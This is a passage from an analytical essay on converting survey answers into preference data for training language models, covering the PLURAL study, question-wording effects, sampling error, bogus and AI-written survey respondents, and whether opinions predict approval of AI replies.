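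The comparisons sometimes mix the three. Suh and colleagues read their trained models' shares from letter probabilities, but had one of the baselines write out its percentages. Model settings can also change the shares. Wu and colleagues report reading probabilities at a temperature of 0.1 with a "top-p" of 0.9. Temperature controls how strongly a model favors its likeliest answer, and top-p discards the least likely answers once the others add up to 90%. At a temperature of 0.1, a 60–40 split becomes 98–2, and the cutoff then removes the smaller answer. If these settings applied before the researchers read the shares, they could explain part of the "majority-default collapse" that Wu and colleagues found with simpler prompts. Averaging over many perspectives would partly hide the effect.

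The choice of distance can also decide which model looks better. The two models in this table are invented, but the survey column is the real EU climate question:

| Answer | Survey | Model that drops the minority | Model that keeps every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good job | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Somewhat good job | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| Somewhat bad job | 24% | 24% | 36% |
| Very bad job | 8% | 0% | 8% |
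| Don't know or refused | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wasserstein distance, in steps | | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Total variation distance ranks the model that never gives the answer chosen by one person in twelve above the model that keeps every answer. The other two measures rank them the other way, because the Jensen-Shannon distance penalizes a missing answer heavily and the Wasserstein distance counts the move from "very bad" to "somewhat good" as two steps. Even with these measures, a low average over hundreds of questions could include many on which a minority answer has disappeared. This would be visible if papers also reported how often a model gives almost no probability to an answer that at least 5% of people chose.

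A national average can likewise be right even when the predictions for two groups are reversed. Wu and colleagues checked for such errors by rebuilding subgroup answers from the original survey files, which covered 79% of the groups they had modeled. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance was 0.21 for countries and 0.27 for subgroups. The errors partly cancel in the national figures, but at the subgroup level the method kept most of its advantage over a version with only one perspective per group.

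Some of the measured error is sampling error in the surveys. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), the OpinionQA groups defined by two characteristics have a median of 132 respondents, and the smallest have 30. Even before weighting, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points with 132 respondents and 18 points with 30. A model that exactly matched the true shares for groups of that size could still appear to be several points off.

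## Using a language model to write preference pairs from survey answers

Survey answer options are much shorter than a chatbot's usual replies. Some researchers have therefore shown a language model a respondent's answers and had it write a realistic question from that person, a reply they should like and a reply they should dislike. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,000 people in 20 countries.

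Earlier work gave another reason not to train on survey answers alone. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate model for each of ten cultures and tested every model on classifying offensive texts from all ten. Their distinctiveness score is 1 if, for every culture, the model trained for that culture does best on its texts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.76 when trained on World Values Survey answers alone and 0.89 when they added descriptions of everyday social norms. For two other models, the same addition raised the score by only 0.02.

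### How PLURAL turns answers into pairs

The Integrated Values Survey file stores every item in its own column, even when interviewers asked several together. Agarwal and colleagues regrouped the items into 59 sets. This let them give the writing model related answers together, such as how important someone finds family, work and leisure, before it generated a dilemma about them.

The researchers kept only the groups about what people ought to do or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about how the world is (such as whether elections are fair) and about personal practice (such as how often people attend religious services). This filter addresses a weakness of the Pew re-analysis, which assigned a reward even to the answer of having heard nothing about an oil project. This distinction is hard to make, though. Two of the researchers labeled the 59 groups separately and disagreed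 on 12. They kept the 35 groups that either of them had labeled as about values, then added six after a review, for a total of 41.

They drew 100 respondents from each country, matching the national population's mix of sex, age and education. A sample this small can still misrepresent national opinion, because a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

For each person and each group of questions, a language model received the questions, the person's answers and their demographic profile, including their country. It then wrote five scenarios, each with two short, opposed replies. The software picked the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. In a second step, a model expanded each reply into a full answer. It received only the scenario and the position to defend, so it could not check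 the longer text against the survey.

Five pairs per person in each of 41 groups would make 410,000 pairs for 2,000 people, somewhat short of the about 500,000 that the paper reports. Either way, the roughly 20,000 pairs for each country reflect the opinions of only 100 people, and generating more pairs from the same answers would not make the sample more informative about the country.

### What the writing model adds

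One published example starts from the profile of a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. In the scenario, her coworkers are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents at their factory in a month, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred reply advises her not to join, because an unofficial strike offers little legal protection, and suggests reporting the dangers to the company or a safety agency. The dispreferred reply leans toward striking, because management can't fire everyone and waiting for the next accident is also risky.

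The survey asks people whether they have joined an unofficial strike, might join one or would never do so, and the respondent presumably answered "would never". She said nothing about a factory or accidents. Someone who rules out strikes in general might make an exception for dangerous machinery, so the scenario could reverse the preference it is supposed to illustrate.

The model also invents the losing reply. The respondent might have liked a third option best, such as asking a union to call an official strike, but the pair compares only the two positions the model wrote.

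The language model also determines how strongly the two responses in a pair contrast. Agarwal and colleagues instructed it to "take sides" and to argue strongly for both the selected and the unselected answer. The World Values Survey asks how far abortion is justifiable on a scale from 1 to 10. Answers of 6 and 10 are on the same side, and the model was not told to write a milder contrast for the 6. DPO then treats each pair as one win for the preferred response.

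A rejected reply written by a language model may harm training less than one would expect. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that DPO's performance depends largely on the quality of the preferred replies and less on the quality of the rejected ones. But that research is about improving replies in general. If the aim is to teach a model someone's values, the result makes it more important that the person would actually prefer the preferred reply, which the language model also writes.

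Another risk, which Wu and Bodhwani point out, is that a model can respond to a demographic label with stereotypes instead of observed preferences. In PLURAL's other full example, an Indian man over 60 with less than a primary education asks whether to give up growing rice during a drought. His family has grown it in their village for generations. But his published profile lists a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people and no occupation. The model seems to have added the village and the rice farming based on a stereotype of old Indian men with little schooling.

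### Checks on the generated data

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether differences between countries remain after the conversion, using 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. A simple classifier identified a person's country from the original answers with 89.4% accuracy. For the generated data, they converted the replies into embeddings, subtracted the embedding of each dispreferred reply from that of the preferred one, and averaged the differences for each person. The classifier was 78.0% accurate with these averages, compared with 20% for guessing.

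The subtraction removes details that both replies share, such as place names, but not stereotypes about what people in a country value. Each profile included the person's country, so the writing model could have made the preferred replies more typically "Japanese" or "Brazilian" than the person's answers were, which would also make the country easier to identify. Generating the pairs again without the country in the profile would show how much of the 78% comes from the answers.

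The researchers also measured how much respondents from the same country differ from one another. They divided each distance between two people by the average for that dataset, then compared the distributions before and after the conversion. The distributions differed by 0.051 on average, or about 5% of the typical distance between two people. Because of the division, this check would not detect a conversion that made everybody more alike by the same proportion. It also can't show whether people who gave similar answers ended up with similar pairs, since it compares only the overall spread.

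The researchers read 50 pairs and judged that 98% were faithful to the survey answers and 78% used explicit demographic details. With one failure in 50, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. They also noticed some cultural mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

### What training on the pairs achieved

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of the five countries. They gave the models 900 dilemmas, such as whether to award bonuses by merit or equally. GPT-5 Mini scored the replies from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, including assertiveness and respect for hierarchy. The target scores came from GLOBE, an older study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE is independent of the Integrated Values Survey, but middle managers are not a representative sample of a country's population.

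Training reduced the average gap between a model's scores and its country's scores by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Naming the country in the prompt reduced the gap by at most 6.3%. But after training, scores for humane orientation were further from the targets, and those for gender egalitarianism had barely changed.

For India, the researchers also generated pairs from PersonaHub, a collection of invented personas, using the same models and the same two steps.

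| Training data for India | Average gap | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| 5,000 pairs from invented personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 pairs from survey answers | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All PLURAL pairs for India | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The survey-based pairs clearly worked better, but the survey answers may not be the only reason. The personas were those whose descriptions contained "india", so they didn't match the Indian population, and their scenarios didn't start from survey questions about values. A stricter comparison would keep PLURAL's profiles and questions but replace the answers with other people's.

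People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared replies from the trained and original models. They picked the trained model's reply with a probability of 0.66 overall, 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil. The result in Brazil was not statistically different from chance. When they compared the trained model's replies with those of a model trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between AI responses, the probability was 0.57 overall, which was also not statistically different from chance.

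The evaluators judged which reply was "more typical" of values in their country, so these figures don't measure which replies people like. They also said which reply was closer to their own values, but the paper doesn't report those answers because the sample was too small to represent a population. The dilemmas were the 36 on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the difference between the models would probably be less noticeable in ordinary use.

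### Differences between countries that training lost

The five trained models differ much less than the five countries do. On the GLOBE dimensions, two countries differ by 0.494 points on average and two models by 0.089, so the models kept only about 18% of the variation between countries. Agarwal and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, which kept 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two, so DPO causes some of the loss. The rest is harder to attribute, because the survey answers may never have contained differences as large as those between GLOBE's managers.

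Around three quarters of India's improvement probably came from a shift that all five trained models share. India's gap fell by 0.361, about four times the average distance between two of the trained models. If the Indian model is about as far from the others as they are from each other, a model trained on Japanese or Brazilian pairs would have a gap of at most about 1.03 on India's profile, which is still 21% below the original model's gap.

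The shared shift may be a real improvement, since the original model could be wrong about all five countries in the same way. But it isn't evidence that the Indian model learned what is distinctive about India. Scoring each country's model against every other country's profile, much as Adilazuarda and colleagues did with offensive texts, would separate the shared shift from what is specific to each country. Indian evaluators could also compare the Indian model with the Japanese one.

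The models may also fail to reflect disagreement within a country. Each model learned from all 100 of its country's respondents together, and the evaluation used only average scores, which wouldn't reveal a loss of minority views.

### Testing whether the pairs are faithful

PLURAL's method assumes that survey answers carry over to concrete situations. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected both survey answers and value priorities in concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted which values people put first in a particular situation, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Language models simulating members of a culture understated the diversity of people's values and reflected some subgroups more than others.

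*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) comes closest to testing generated scenarios directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote ten World Values Survey items as dilemmas with two options, and 65 Vietnamese respondents answered the original items and 30 of the dilemmas, three for each item. For six of the ten items, respondents' survey answers were significantly related to their dilemma choices in at least one of two statistical tests.

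The correlation was fairly strong for the importance of God (0.65) and respect for authority (0.58). For trust it was −0.30, which seems to mean that people who trusted others more chose the trusting option less often. Signing petitions, which comes from the same set of survey questions as joining unofficial strikes, showed no significant relationship. Some of the failures have an obvious cause. For example, people report how happy they are in the survey, but they had to choose between happiness and duty in the dilemmas.

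Before this test, two people and a language model had reviewed 300 of the dilemmas for relevance, neutrality and realism, and at least two of the three had approved 296. Evidently, a scenario can seem to match a question well without producing matching answers. PLURAL's review of 50 pairs was the same kind of check, so its 98% result is only modestly reassuring.

A better test would be to show the pairs to the people whose answers produced them. The survey's respondents are anonymous, so researchers would have to recruit new ones, ask them the same questions and generate pairs from their answers. Participants would then choose between the replies in each pair without knowing which one the model wrote as the preferred reply.

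High agreement wouldn't be enough to show that the pairs reflect participants' survey answers, because the preferred reply might just give more sensible advice. Participants would also need to judge pairs written from their own profile but with somebody else's answers. If they agreed with both sets equally often, their own answers would have contributed nothing. They should be able to say that they like neither reply or hardly care which is better, and repeating some pairs a few weeks later would show how consistent their judgments are.

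### Conversions in which the model writes less

*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) avoids some of these problems by giving the language model a smaller role. The researchers had a model reword 94 World Values Survey questions in 20 ways each, then trained other models to predict a group's median answer. The language model didn't invent scenarios or replies, so every label can be traced to the survey. But a median discards disagreement, just as keeping only the most popular answer does. The researchers also found that an attacker with access to a model trained on regional answers could often tell which region a set of answers came from.

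*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) takes its longer texts from real people. It combines about 411,000 survey records, some from Pew's American Trends Panel, with 44,000 interview dialogues from public videos and oral history books. The survey records keep their printed answer options, and the interviews show how people explain themselves at length. However, people in public videos are not a random sample, and their interviews don't explain the survey respondents' answers. A pollster could collect both kinds of data from the same people by asking some respondents to talk through their answers after the questionnaire.

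## How question design and sampling change the answers

Letting people talk through their answers would also show how much those answers depend on the questionnaire. Pollsters usually study this by giving randomly chosen people different versions of the same question. The results matter for every conversion described so far, because each one treats the recorded answer as correct.

### The answer list

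After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. Some heard a list of five issues, and others answered in their own words. According to Pew Research Center's *High Marks for the Campaign, a High Bar for Obama* (2008), 58% chose the economy from the list, but only 35% named it unprompted. A researcher comparing the economy with all other answers combined would record a win for the economy from the first version and a loss from the second.

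Comparisons between the economy and any single issue change less. Among voters who heard the list, the economy beats the war in Iraq, which got 10%, about 85% of the time. Among voters who answered in their own words, no other single issue got more than 9%, so the economy still wins at least about 80% of the time. These voters were far more likely to name something that wasn't on the list (43%, compared with 8% of those who heard it).

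The experiment is also a rough test of Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the ratio between two options' choice probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. Among voters who named one of the five issues, the economy got about 64% with the list and at least 61% without it, which is close to what the axiom predicts. The axiom fails for energy policy, which fewer than 0.5% of voters named without the list. At the same ratio to the economy, energy should have got less than 1% with the list, but it got 6%. In the Luce-Shepard model, the reward gap between the economy and energy is 2.3 with the list and at least 4.2 without it.

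The list also omitted taxes, which some of John McCain's voters cared about. When McCain voters answered in their own words, the share naming the economy fell from 46% to 18%, and 8% mentioned taxes or redistribution, more than mentioned Iraq or health care. No preference pair made from the list version could include taxes.

Even the label on an option can change which option wins. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether domestic or foreign policy was the more important focus for President Bush, and domestic policy won by 52% to 34%. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and domestic policy lost by 33% to 52%. Among respondents who chose one of the two options, domestic policy's win rate fell from 60% to 39%.

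Asking everyone to answer in their own words would avoid these problems, but many people would skip the question. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* covers 92 such questions on the American Trends Panel. On average, about 18% of respondents gave no answer, compared with 1% to 2% on questions with a list of answers to choose from. The highest rate, 52%, was for a question about further ways to reduce inequality between Black and White people. People who answer a hard question like that have probably thought about it more than those who skip it.

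#### Offering "Don't know"

When Pew Research Center asked a random half of its American respondents how much confidence they had in Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, 34% said "some" and 42% said "not too much". The other half could also answer that they had never heard of him. In that half, the share for "some" was 14 points lower and the share for "not too much" was 17 points lower, while the shares for "a lot" and "none at all" hardly changed.

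The extra option barely changes the win rate of "some" against "not too much", which is 45% without it and 44% with it. Comparisons between moderate and strong answers change more. The two strong answers together drew at most 24% of responses. If they drew exactly 24%, the moderate answers together beat them 76% of the time without the extra option and 65% with it. Many of the moderate answers evidently came from people who didn't know who Modi was.

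Dropping "Don't know" answers from the data afterwards has a different effect. It underrepresents the groups that give them more often, which in these experiments included women, people without a college degree and the youngest respondents. Suppose two groups each make up half of a population, and 40% of the first and 10% of the second say they don't know. Dropping those answers leaves the first group with only 40% of the data. Reweighting the remaining answers restores the group's size, but it assumes that the people who were dropped would have answered like those who remain.

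### Wording and order

In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew that they favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 25% opposed it. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were in favor and 48% against. If each respondent who chose a side counts as one comparison, "favor" wins 73% of comparisons under the first wording and 47% under the second. Both versions are valid, since the second describes a deadlier war, but a training pair whose prompt mentions only "military action in Iraq" could take its label from either.

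A change of wording can change answers even when it adds no information. In 2005, 51% favored letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", and 44% favored letting them "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide". Qi and colleagues used reworded World Values Survey questions that no one had asked respondents, and some of those rewordings might also have changed the answers by several points.

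Earlier questions matter too. In November 2008, Pew asked whether Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama or stand up to him, and whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans or stand up to them. These are the shares who said "work with":

| | Democrats asked about first | Republicans asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic leaders should work with Republicans | 82% | 71% |
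| Republican leaders should work with Obama | 81% | 66% |

After answering about one party, people seem to have applied the same standard to the other. The gap between the two items is 16 points when comparing only first answers, which the other item could not have influenced. Within a single questionnaire, the gap is 1 or 5 points, depending on the order. This makes comparisons between items in a battery less informative, because people who keep their answers consistent produce ties. Pew's published figures for the two items, 77% and 74%, match the averages of the two orders. Varying the order therefore stops one context from dominating, but the result still blends the effects of both.

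The position of an answer on the screen has a smaller effect on average. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* reports one case in which respondents ticked the personal traits that described them. Whichever trait came first was ticked by 57%, and whichever came last by 42%. But across 21 surveys, the average difference was 3 points for lists of this kind and zero when people answered each item separately.

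Shuffling the list stops any one option from benefiting more than another, but it does not restore the true shares. Suppose the true shares of four answers are 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and a tenth of respondents pick whichever answer is at the top. The recorded shares will be about 56.5%, 29.5%, 9.7% and 4.3%. The ranking is still right, but the least popular answer's share has more than doubled, and the reward gap between the most and least popular answers has shrunk from 3.4 to 2.6. Researchers can sometimes check for this. In its political typology questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) instructs programmers to record in the data file the order in which each respondent saw the options.

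### Agreeing, ticking and answering item by item

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured this by showing some respondents a political claim, such as that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump, and others its denial. If respondents had no bias toward agreeing, the share who accept the claim should equal the share who reject the denial. The gap between these shares was about 15 points in the original 2020 survey, 12 points when Cruz and colleagues repeated it on the same online platform, and 5 points on a better panel.

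Even a 5-point difference can reverse a close comparison. A claim that 52% of people accept when it is worded positively would get only 47% support when it is worded negatively. In training pairs, "agree" would be the preferred response slightly too often, whatever the statement, and a chatbot could learn that bias. Pew recommends having people choose between two opposing statements instead.

The original analysis had found that less educated people were the most prone to agree. Cruz and colleagues found that 14 of the 2,055 respondents in that survey had an education level of −3105, the platform's code for "None of the above", which the analysis had treated as a number. Without those 14 people, respondents who reported a postgraduate degree looked the most prone to agree. On the better panel, education made no difference. Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents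 produced the pattern. A researcher who converted the first dataset into preference pairs separately for each education level would have introduced a false difference between the groups.

Pollsters can also show people a list and ask them to tick everything that applies, or ask for a yes or no on each item. In 2018, Pew randomly assigned 4,581 adults to one format or the other and asked about misfortunes such as losing a home to foreclosure. Answering item by item raised the reported rates by an average of 8 percentage points. Pew considers the higher figures more accurate, since people have little reason to invent such events. Ranking the items by how often people reported them gave almost the same order in both formats. The only difference was that bankruptcy trailed addiction treatment by 27% to 28% on the list but led by 37% to 32% item by item.

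A researcher can usually trust the order of items in a select-all list but not the size of the gaps between them, and shouldn't read an unticked box as a rejection. The order may be less reliable for questions about values than for questions about events. In an earlier Pew experiment, 44% ticked "honor and duty are my core values" on a list, but 78% said it described them well when they had to answer for each trait, which moved it from fourth place to second. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* describes another study in which the two formats differed by 24 points on average across 16 choices.

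### Ratings against rankings

The battery method infers which of two items a person prefers from separate ratings. In the 1980 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, researchers tested whether ratings and rankings agree. *The Measurement of Values for Children* compares two groups of parents from that experiment. One group of 655 ranked 13 qualities in children, such as honesty, obedience and good manners, by picking the three most desirable and the top one of those, and the three least important and the bottom one of those. The other 318 rated each quality from "extremely important" to "not at all important".

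The rankings and ratings produced nearly identical average orders, with a rank correlation of 0.966. Of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 qualities, only four were in opposite orders, all of them fairly close, and one more was tied. For example, manners was narrowly ahead of self-control in the rankings and narrowly behind it in the ratings.

Gaps between the items were much larger in the rankings than in the ratings, where parents could call everything important and many did. About 66% of parents who ranked the items put honesty in their top three and 6% put being a good student there, a ratio of 11 to 1. Among those who rated them, 66% called honesty extremely important and 24% said the same of being a good student, a ratio of less than 3 to 1.

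Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, reached a similar conclusion from the 1980 data. Ranking and rating gave the same order of priorities for the whole sample but different results for how individual parents differed. Parents who ranked independence higher tended to rank obedience lower, but parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. The correlation between the underlying factors in the ratings was 0.68, probably because some parents rate everything highly. Education, income, race and other background characteristics explained 44% of the variation in parents' priorities in the rankings and 27% in the ratings.

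Ratings are adequate for ordering items nationally, but they are riskier for steerable pluralism, which depends on how groups differ. Comparing ratings only within each person's answers helps, but it can't break ties. People give fewer tied ratings if they first pick their most and least important items.

Researchers disagree about whether rankings or ratings measure values better. *The Measurement of Values for Children* favors rankings, mainly because people's background characteristics predict their rankings better than their ratings. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, argue that ratings are more valid. Part of the disagreement is about whether people hold some values equally important. If someone values honesty and obedience equally, a ranking forces them to report a preference they don't have.

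### How settled the answers are

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers are not real opinions. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Correlations between answers two years apart were roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for most policy questions but above 0.7 for party loyalty. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, the answers fitted a model in which a minority had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random.

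If 65% of people give the same answer when asked a yes-or-no question twice, a model in which people either have firm opinions or answer at random implies that 30% have firm opinions and 70% answer at random. But the repeat rate would also be 65% if everyone had a firm opinion and the question was so vague that each person gave the answer that didn't match their opinion about 23% of the time. Asking a third time doesn't distinguish these explanations, because under both, 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times.

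Critics of Converse, starting with Christopher Achen in 1975, preferred the second explanation. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported it in 2008 by averaging many questions on the same broad subject. Errors on separate questions partly cancel out, and the averages were much more stable than single answers, approaching the stability of party loyalty. A standard formula gives an idea of the gain. If any two questions have a correlation of r, the average of k questions has a correlation with the average of k similar ones of

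k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r at 0.4, five questions give 0.77 and ten give 0.87.

Averaging a person's answers to several questions helps estimate where they stand in general, for instance to group respondents by outlook instead of party. It helps less with a preference pair, which concerns one question. Someone's average over ten questions on regulation doesn't show what they think about the pace of AI.

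On a single question, unstable answers pull the win rate toward 50%. If everyone picks the option they don't prefer 23% of the time, a true split of 80 to 20 shows up as 66 to 34. The majority's preferred option still wins, but surveying more people would not correct the margin. A model trained to match the 66% would reproduce people's mistakes along with their disagreement.

### Who answers

Sampling error is easier to calculate. For a subgroup of 150 people, the margin of error on a share of 50% is

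1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150) = 8.0 percentage points

If weighting reduces precision as much as it did in Pew's Wave 198, those 150 people provide only as much precision as a simple random sample of 109, and the margin of error rises to 9.4 points.

The margin of error for one answer's lead over another is even larger, because each person who switches from A to B lowers A's share and raises B's by the same amount. The table assumes that 80% of the group chose either A or B and includes the same loss of precision from weighting.

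| Respondents | Margin on one share | Margin on A's lead | Chance of reversing a true lead of 5 points | Chance of reversing a true lead of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 9.4 | 17 | 28% | 12% |
| 600 | 4.7 | 8 | 12% | 1% |
| 2,400 | 2.4 | 4 | 1% | under 0.1% |

In a sample of 150 people, a lead of less than about 17 points could be due to chance. If a researcher built preference pairs from 1,000 questions, each with a sample this size and a true lead of 45% to 35% for answer A over answer B, B would come out ahead on about 120 of them. These errors do the most harm when the researcher keeps only the most popular answer and discards the percentages.

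A pollster can reduce this error by interviewing more people from small groups. For one recent survey, Pew Research Center selected every non-Hispanic Asian adult on its panel.

The great majority of the people Pew tries to recruit never join, and a larger sample doesn't correct for their absence. If people who agree to take surveys are more trusting or more interested in public affairs than others of the same age, education and party, weights can't correct for that either.

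### False respondents and AI-generated answers

Online opt-in polls, which people join through advertisements or by signing up, can also include bogus respondents. In November 2024, Pew ran one with 11,114 respondents and asked four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 18% failed at least one of the four questions.

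These respondents are especially likely to distort comparisons between groups because they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. The share flagged by the trap questions was 22 points higher among Hispanic respondents than among non-Hispanic White ones. Suppose 22% of a group's supposed members say yes to everything, and 40% of its real members would say yes to a particular question. The survey would record 53% saying yes, so the group would appear to support something that most of its real members oppose.

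Removing false respondents is harder than detecting that they exist. Before screening, 7% of the sample said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. Dropping people who failed the trap questions cut that share to 1%. Keeping only people who matched a voter file raised it to 12%, partly because many honest people had refused to give their name and address. All three screening methods that Mercer tested made the poll's estimate of the 2024 vote slightly less accurate. False respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, and their answers had partly offset the sample's excess of Democratic voters.

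#### Answers written by AI

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. The agent evaded detection, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Westwood writes in his abstract, which appears in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

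Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 preprint that looked for such agents in about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and flagged fewer than 1%. On a thirteenth platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16% of 400 responses. Most of the flagged Mechanical Turk responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts, because their answers were poor, while chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure of quality.

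The survey company Prolific funded the study, employs its lead author and built the detector. In the team's test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. That is a good result against five known systems, but someone selling fake responses would try to build a system that the detector misses. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector.

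Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the alarm confuses three things: people who use a chatbot to help them answer, agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that maintain accounts on a survey platform without human involvement. They say nobody has demonstrated the third. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Still, the distinction is useful, and the evidence so far suggests that dishonest humans are the larger problem.

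Random answers pull every comparison toward a tie, whereas AI-written answers would be coherent and might lean the same way as the models that researchers want to correct. Researchers could then end up training a model on its own opinions, labeled as the public's.

Address-based panels are much better protected against false respondents. Because Pew chooses whom to invite, a fraudster can't open many accounts, and one person's payments hardly justify building an agent to answer. Mercer calls panels recruited offline at random "generally immune" to them. Pew has an interest in saying so, but its data support the claim. In a 2023 comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, against 1% to 2% on randomly recruited panels. Random recruitment doesn't stop a real panelist from having a chatbot answer, though. That wasn't practical when OpinionQA's surveys were run,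 but it could affect more recent waves.

### Errors that more data can shrink

More respondents reduce sampling error, repeated or related questions reduce the error from people who waver, and better recruitment and screening reduce the number of false respondents. None of these methods removes the effects of how the pollster designed the questions. The margin of error for a full Pew wave is 1.6 points, while the experiments on wording, question order and answer lists changed the share of people giving an answer by 7 to 25 points. Interviewing ten times as many people about "foreign policy" would measure their views on foreign policy more precisely, but not their views on the war on terrorism.

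No version of a question is neutral, because every fixed question has some wording, some list of answers and some place in a questionnaire. A pollster can, however, ask several versions and report the range of win rates alongside the margin of error. In 2008, the economy beat every other single issue whether or not Pew gave respondents a list, so "the economy mattered more than Iraq" is a reasonably safe preference pair. Energy's position relative to the economy depended heavily on the list, so a careful researcher would leave that pair out or give it little weight. Comparisons that hold under more than one phrasing are preferable because chatbot users will seldom phrase a question the way Pew did.

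## Do survey answers predict which AI responses people prefer?

Survey respondents choose from a pollster's list of answers, while chatbot users read whole replies. Using survey answers as preference data therefore assumes that a person who holds an opinion will prefer an AI response that expresses it to one that expresses the opposite.

Call the share of people who do so the match rate, m. If a fraction a of the population holds opinion A and everyone else holds B, the response expressing A will win

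a · m + (1 − a) · (1 − m)

of the comparisons. Converting survey answers directly into preference pairs assumes that m is 1. On Pew's question about the pace of AI, that gives "too quickly" 77% of its comparisons with "about the right pace". With a match rate of 80%, a response arguing that AI is advancing too quickly would win only 66% of the time. If the match rate differs between the two sides, the result can reverse. Suppose 60% of people hold A but only 60% of them choose the A response, while 90% of the people who hold B choose the B response. The A response then wins just 40% of comparisons.

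A match rate below 1 has ordinary explanations. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might want a chatbot to give both sides because they are preparing for a debate. They might also reject a response they agree with because it gets a date wrong or takes too long to reach the point.

### Ratings from people whose opinions are known

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. The study recruited 7,434 Americans online and assigned each of them four of 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. For each issue, participants answered a standard survey question, read one AI response to a question adapted from Reddit, and rated their approval of the response. Some responses were the default replies of five AI models. GPT-5.4 wrote others to argue for one side or to give each side a short paragraph. The ratings below run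 from 0, for strong disagreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", to 1, for strong agreement.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4's default reply | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

People's survey answers predicted their ratings. Both conservatives and liberals rated the response that agreed with them 0.27 higher than the one that opposed them, about one step on the five-point rating scale. Of the eight kinds of response tested, the agreeing one had the highest approval on 17 of the 20 issues among conservatives and on 14 among liberals.

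But people liked the agreeing response only 0.06 more than the balanced one, and the gap nearly disappeared when participants rated fairness instead of approval. Survey-derived pairs compare one side's answer with the other's, so a developer who trained only on them would have no data on the balanced response, which had the highest average approval across the two sides.

The averages don't show the large differences between issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the response gave both sides, and on moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. One participant objected to a balanced reply on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". The match rate probably varies by issue and by political side, so a single correction for all survey questions would be wrong.

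Stray and colleagues had each participant read and rate only one response per issue, so the data can't show how many people would pick the agreeing response over the balanced one. A gap of 0.06 could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers agreement, or that a minority strongly prefers it.

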